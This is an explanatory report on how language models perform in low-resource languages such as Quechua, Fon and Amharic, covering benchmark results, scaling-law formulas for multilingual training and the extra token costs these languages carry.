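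Wording is probably not the whole explanation. When native English speakers compared pairs of answers without knowing the input language, they preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 clear choices. Still, the net gap is the better measure of how much scarce text hurts performance, because a model has to translate whether the input is in Portuguese or Quechua.

The average net gap also hides large differences between languages. The 16 languages include Basque and Georgian, which have much more text than most of the others. The next table shows the net gap for the four languages that da Silva and Eicher single out. The last column, from a smaller experiment with 36 questions and four of the models, shows how much the F1 score rose when the model had the article instead of only the question.

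| Language of the article | Net gap | Gain from having the article |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.147 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 0.087 |
| Swahili | −0.016 | 0.090 |
| Fon | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | 0.048 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.059 | 0.016 |

The models did better in Swahili than in Portuguese. Fon, a language of Benin, was at the other extreme, and the models did hardly better with the article in Fon than with no article. The net gap makes this difference look small because even weak scores include the 0.285 that the models could get without the article. With only 36 questions, the figures in the last column are rough, but the difference between Swahili and Fon is too large to ignore. An average for "low-resource languages" combines languages these models read about as well as Portuguese with others they can barely read.

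The gap tended to be larger in the lower resource classes (a correlation of −0.59 over 16 languages). It also tended to rise with tokenizer fertility, but that relationship almost disappeared once da Silva and Eicher controlled for resource class. They measured fertility with a single OpenAI tokenizer rather than each model's own, so this is a weak test of whether splitting words into many tokens hurts performance.

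Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest average gap, 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest gap, 0.062.

### Writing: round-trip translation

The comprehension study did not require models to write in Fon or Quechua. Skorobogat and colleagues tested writing by having models translate a text out of English and back. A judge then compared the result with the original. Both texts were in English, so the judge didn't need to know the languages in between, and nobody had to write reference translations.

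The benchmark has 200 short texts, including scientific abstracts and slang. Each text goes through four languages in a row before returning to English, and there are eight such chains. One runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. Translators generally regard 80 as the pass mark on this scale.

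In results from April 2026, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged above 88 on chains of well-resourced languages and below 50 on the two low-resource chains. The share of texts that scored at least 80 was similarly lower on the low-resource chains.

| Model | Well-resourced chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
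| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 89.5% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini-3-Flash, the only closed model in the comparison, did much better than the others, but six in ten of its texts still failed on the South American chain.

Each chain puts a text through five translations, and errors accumulate, so the fall looks steeper than it would for one translation. If every step independently kept 90% of the texts acceptable, only 59% would pass at the end, which is about what Gemini-3-Flash averaged on the two low-resource chains. The well-resourced chains have the same number of steps, so their lead over the low-resource chains is real. But the results can't show whether Quechua or Guarani caused the drop.

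Round-trip translation tests reading as well as writing, because the model must read each language in the chain. Its results can therefore be compared only loosely with those of the comprehension study, which also used different models. The comparison does fit what Bang and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2022, when the model translated badly from Sundanese and could not translate into it at all.

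Skorobogat and colleagues defend their method by comparing its scores with user ratings on LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. The scores put six versions of open models in almost the same order as the user ratings did (a correlation of 0.94). Scores on INCLUDE and on a translated mathematics test did not match the users' ranking. However, the comparison used only seven languages, all well-resourced, such as French and Korean, so it is weaker evidence that the scores match how speakers of Hausa or Guarani would rate the models.

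They also argue that the usual multilingual benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and mathematics. They classified Qwen3-235B's errors on INCLUDE and found that more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese came from missing facts, not from misreading the question. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of fluency, but missing facts don't explain the gaps on MMLU-ProX, where the questions are the same in every language. GPT-4.1 answered 80% of them correctly in English and 43% in Wolof, so it had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it missed in Wolof but could not use it in that language.

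### When English is not the best language

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding with short grammatical puzzles. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers adapted the puzzles from an English set into 11 other languages. In each language, 40 native speakers took the test, and GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took it 40 times. These models were older than those in the comprehension study.

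| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

GPT-4o got three times as many answers wrong in English as in Spanish. It also did better in Catalan than in English, though Catalan has far less text. Grok-3 did equally well in English, Spanish and Italian. People scored about the same in English and Spanish, so the puzzles were not simply easier in Spanish. People did best in Japanese, so the puzzles were not harder in that language either, but DeepSeek-V3 did no better in it than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question.

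All three models did better in languages closer to Spanish, while closeness to English mattered less or had the opposite effect. The sample has only 12 languages, including Spanish and two close relatives, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

The result shows that English is not always a model's best language, and DeepSeek-R1's higher score in French than in English on MMLU-ProX supports this. Moskvina and colleagues' result is less relevant to low-resource languages, because they tested none with as little text as Wolof or Quechua.

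### Which languages the tests leave out

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, April 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together cover 219 languages. Of these languages, 82 (37%) appear in only one of the benchmarks, so their results can't be checked against a second one.

The low-resource classes 0 and 1 in Joshi and colleagues' scheme account for 65% of the 219 languages, but the tests in those languages cover few kinds of task. Benchmarks test the best-resourced languages on a median of 14 kinds of task, and most languages in classes 0 to 2 on between one and three. For class 0, translation and the classification of short texts, such as judging their sentiment, make up more than half of the test sets. Coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each. A claim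 that a model "supports" such a language may therefore rest on little more than a translation score.

Most tests are still translations. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each dataset once for every language it covers and found that 56% of these entries were translations, 36% were original to the language, and the rest were partly adapted. Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share of original material because of projects devoted to African languages. AfroBench, one of the broadest collections for the region, covers 15 tasks in 64 African languages.

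The Indigenous languages of the Americas have nothing on that scale. Of roughly 2,400 entries in the audit, 23 are for the Americas and four are for Oceania. Quechua, Aymara and Guarani, which come from one of the regions with the fewest tests, are among the languages in which the models of 2026 did worst.

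## Does scaling narrow or widen the gap?

Larger language models usually score higher in every language they cover, so the gap narrows only if scores in low-resource languages rise faster than in English. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, with similar training text and the same tokenizer, so comparing models within a family nearly isolates the effect of size. Between generations, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the training data and methods also change, and developers often don't say how.

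### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on XCOPA

Two low-resource languages can fare very differently when a new model replaces an old one. Ahuja and colleagues tested both models in English, Haitian Creole, Quechua and other languages on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | English | Haitian Creole | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, GPT-3.5 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
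| Score, GPT-4 | 99.6% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Gap in points, GPT-3.5 | – | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| Gap in points, GPT-4 | – | 6.4 | 41.0 |
| Margin above chance, relative to English, GPT-3.5 | 100% | 46% | 10% |
| Margin above chance, relative to English, GPT-4 | 100% | 87% | 17% |
| Errors per English error, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12.7 | 20.6 |
| Errors per English error, GPT-4 | 1 | 17.0 | 103.5 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gap in accuracy between English and Haitian Creole shrank by three-quarters in percentage points, but the ratio of Haitian Creole errors to English errors rose. That ratio is unstable because GPT-4 got only two of the 500 English questions wrong. Errors in Haitian Creole fell from 140 to 34, so GPT-4 was much more useful to speakers of the language.

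In Quechua, GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing, and GPT-4 got only 20 more questions right, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored much higher after translation into English. That score is doubtful, but it suggests that GPT-4's main obstacle was reading Quechua.

Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French, which may have helped GPT-4, while Quechua has no close relative with much text. Ahuja and colleagues chose the prompts for GPT-3.5 and reused them for GPT-4 to save money, so the prompts do not explain the improvement. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the details of its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from size.

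### Different sizes of the same model

Within a model family, larger models do better on average but don't reliably have smaller gaps. In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten tasks in English and 16 other languages. They machine-translated the English items, and for nearly all tasks three native speakers corrected each translation. The next table shows average scores over all 17 languages on four of the tasks.

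| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Science | Completing code | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 63.4 | 23.8 | 52.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 79.7 | 35.8 | 69.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 63.4 | 27.6 | 68.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 77.8 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 72.0 | 23.9 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 75.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

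Huang and colleagues measured the gap on each task by subtracting each language's score from the English score, counting the difference as zero if the language scored higher than English, and averaging the 16 results. In most model families, the larger model had the smaller gap on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In Gemma 2, the smaller model had the smaller gap on most tasks.

The gap widens partly because it is measured in points. A model that can hardly do a task in any language has a small gap. The science questions have four options, so the smallest models' averages of 24% to 28% are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a small model scores 30% in English and 25% in Telugu on such a test, and a large one scores 60% and 50%. The gap doubles from 5 points to 10, even though only the large model does better than guessing in Telugu.

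Random error also makes it hard to tell which of two models has the smaller gap. The mathematics test has 250 problems per language, so a score near 78% is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The same English score is used in all 16 subtractions, so its error does not average out. BenchMAX shows that size does not reliably close the gap, but its results are too noisy to show that size has no effect.

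The same languages also tend to be weak at every model size. On most tasks, ranking the languages by score gave a similar order for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with correlations mostly above 0.7, and the same was true of the small and large versions of Qwen2.5. This is expected if the shared training text largely determines which languages are weak. BenchMAX's least-resourced languages, such as Swahili and Telugu, still have far more text than Quechua or Wolof, so its results are weak evidence about the languages with the least text.

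*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) added 18 languages, including some smaller ones, to an existing mathematics test and ran 27 models on it. Native speakers checked every translation. The test has 500 problems at four levels of difficulty, and a correct answer at the hardest level counts eight times as much as one at the easiest. On average, the models scored 2.15 points lower in the added languages than in four well-resourced ones, including English and Russian. The difference ranged from 0.67 points for Greek and Polish to 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic.

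Larger recent models, especially GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had steadier scores across languages, while smaller models were often unstable. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because these two models are also newer than many of the others and their developers have not published their sizes. The small average gap is also not very reassuring, because the smallest models solved few problems in any language, so their scores could not differ much between languages.

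Some of the gap may also come from the limit of 2,000 tokens that Hämmerl and colleagues set for each answer, which the models often reached before finishing. Amharic, Odia and Hindi problems take more tokens than English ones, so the limit probably hurt performance more when a model reasoned in those languages. But the limit can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was as large for Chuvash as for Amharic, even though Chuvash is written in Cyrillic and its problems were not much longer than the English ones.

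Translation into a well-resourced language brought little improvement here, although it had helped GPT-4 a lot with Quechua. Telling the models to reason in English also helped little. Higher scores were more closely associated with a general ability to follow instructions, such as putting the final answer in the required box. People who read a sample of the answers found the reasoning less coherent in the added languages, with frequent switches into English.

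### The curse of multilinguality

A model stores what it learns about all its languages in the same parameters, so adding languages without making the model larger can worsen its predictions in each of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, a term from the XLM-R paper. Larger models have more room, which is a reason to expect size to help. Adding languages can also improve a model, because text in one language can make it better at another. This effect is called cross-lingual transfer.

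Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, where lower is better. Their formula for the loss in one language is:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of training languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was or how much text it had, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The middle term is the loss from limited capacity, and the last is the loss from limited text.

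The fitted value of φ was 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 16% if the model stays the same size. The value of ψ was −0.04, so the same change lowers the text term by about 5%, because of transfer. The curse is mild, but to cover four times as many languages without a higher loss, a developer still needs a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because each language benefits from the others. The larger model and additional text require about 3.8 times as much computing.

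That calculation assumes an equal amount of text for every language and no repetition. There isn't enough Quechua text to meet those conditions. Developers usually respond to such shortages by training on the same text several times, but each repetition helps less than the last. In a second formula, Longpre and colleagues replace D with the effective amount of text, which has three parts: text in the language itself, text in up to three other languages and text in all the remaining languages. They weight each of the last two parts by how much that text helps.

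They also discount repeated text. If a language has U tokens of unique text and the model trains on D tokens of it, with D larger than U, the effective amount is:

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. With an invented λ of 0.5, training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 2.6 times as much unique text. Training on it ten times raises that multiple to almost 3.0, and further repetition can't raise it past 3. In general, the limit is U × (1 + 1/λ), where U is the amount of unique text, so it is lower for languages with less text. In the runs, the returns from further training shrank visibly even for Hindi and Swahili, which both have far more text than Quechua.

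The formulas predict that a larger model narrows the gap only up to a point. As N grows, the capacity term shrinks towards zero in every language, but the text term, which is larger where text is scarce, remains. Performance in a low-resource language can then improve only through new text, better text or transfer.

How much transfer helps depends on the pair of languages. Longpre and colleagues compared training on two languages in equal parts with training on one alone, and scored each pair above zero if the second language helped and below zero if it interfered. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Interference was weaker on average between languages with the same script (−0.23) than between languages with different scripts (−0.39). English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language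 in the study.

This may explain why PluraMath found a smaller gap for Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 speakers, than for Amharic, which has 32 million. Lower Sorbian is a Slavic language related to Polish and Czech, and it uses the Latin alphabet.

The formulas describe loss, though, and a small difference in loss can mean a large or small difference in test scores. The largest models in the runs were also far smaller than today's leading ones. The general prediction that scarce text limits how much larger models improve is more reliable than any exact figure for a frontier model.

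### What else changes between generations

Models can also improve without getting larger. In BenchMAX, Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B in mathematics (83.8 against 79.7) and science (42.6 against 35.8), averaged over all 17 languages.

Further training can also make a model worse at some tasks. DeepSeek trained versions of several open models on reasoning written by its R1 model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, this raised the programming score from 34.7 to 54.8 but lowered the score for translating out of English from 31.5 to 26.0. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the mathematics score fell from 63.4 to 46.9, and the score for translating out of English fell from 24.6 to 12.2. Huang and colleagues noticed that the smaller retrained models tended to repeat themselves when reasoning in languages other than English.

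OpenAI's models became less dependent on translation. The next table compares Ahuja and colleagues' results for two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-003 and the later gpt-3.5-turbo (called GPT-3.5 in the XCOPA table above). Scores are averaged over languages, first with the original text and then after machine translation into English.

| Test | text-davinci-003, original | Translated | gpt-3.5-turbo, original | Translated |
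|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| XCOPA | 75.2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.7 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 93.8 |

On XStoryCloze, translation raised the older model's score by 20.1 points and the newer model's by 6.1. GPT-4 averaged 96.5 on the original text, higher than either earlier model scored with translation. On XNLI and XCOPA, translation also helped the newer model less, but partly because that model did worse than the older one on the translated items.

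These averages hide the weakest languages, and each test covers a different set. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to correct for that. They took 1,364 scores from Ahuja and colleagues' study, covering 13 models and variants on 11 datasets, and analysed them in three steps:

1. A statistical model estimates the score that a typical language model would get in each language on each task. It adds an effect for the language and an effect for the task to an overall average.
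2. Dividing a model's actual score by this expected score gives a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model did as well as a typical model.
3. The spread of a model's ratios, as a fraction of their average, measures how unevenly it serves the languages.

The correction makes a large difference for some languages. A simple average puts Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages because it appears only in XCOPA, where scores are high. After the correction, it ranks 34th.

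The average ratio rose and the spread fell from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, so OpenAI's later models were both better and more even across languages. But mBERT and Google's mT5-Base, which are much older and weaker, had less spread than GPT-4, so a small spread can also mean that a model is mediocre in every language.

However, the spread doesn't measure the gap with English, because the expected score for Quechua comes from how other models do in Quechua. If they all do badly, the expected score is low, and a model that does just as badly gets a ratio of 1. GPT-4 can therefore have a smaller spread despite its 41-point gap in Quechua on XCOPA.

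In a later version of *The Token Tax*, Lundin (2026) compared ten models on AfriMMLU, a version of MMLU with five subjects in 16 African languages. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write out long chains of steps before answering. They scored higher than other models in both high- and low-resource languages, and had narrower gaps between the two than earlier generations. The gap was still wide, averaging 30 points between English and the African languages according to Lundin's conference poster for the study. The reasoning models were also newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

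### The cost in tokens

Developers choose the tokenizer before they train a model and normally use the same one for every size in a family, so a larger model splits an Amharic sentence into as many pieces as a small one. Even a model that answered equally well in every language could therefore cost more to use in some of them.

*Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. Amharic needed up to 10 times as many tokens as English with the older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many with the newest commercial one, close to the 7.4 times that Somide measured with GPT-5's tokenizer. Indigenous South American languages needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as many. Quechua thus needs far fewer tokens than Amharic, but models often read it very badly, so languages that need fewer tokens don't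 always have smaller gaps in scores.

The token ratio stays the same in a larger model, but the extra cost can grow. If an English message costs one cent with a small model and five cents with a large one, the same message in Amharic, at 6.8 times the tokens, costs 6.8 cents and 34 cents. The Amharic speaker's extra cost therefore rises from 5.8 cents to 29. Token limits cause a similar problem, because at that ratio PluraMath's limit of 2,000 tokens leaves room for about as much Amharic reasoning as 294 tokens would in English.

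Training also costs more. Lundin estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples training cost and time, because the model compares every token in a text with every other. This is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure, since much of a model's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

High fertility, meaning more tokens per word, may also lower scores, although its effect is hard to separate from that of scarce training text. Lundin found that accuracy on AfriMMLU fell by 18 points for each extra token per word, and that fertility accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in accuracy.

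In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett (2025) found that simply enlarging the vocabulary did not reduce the extra tokens, but choosing the best vocabulary size for each language did, as did letting a single token run across the space between two words. The text used to build the vocabulary also matters. A vocabulary Camara built from Portuguese reduced the token burden of Guarani and Quechua by about 24% compared with the global tokenizers.

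Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is much harder than choosing a good one at the start. According to Camara, most models used outside the United States and China are fine-tuned versions of a few existing models. Fine-tuning leaves the vocabulary unchanged. A developer in Paraguay who fine-tunes one of these models for Guarani may get better answers, but each Guarani sentence will still take as many tokens as before.
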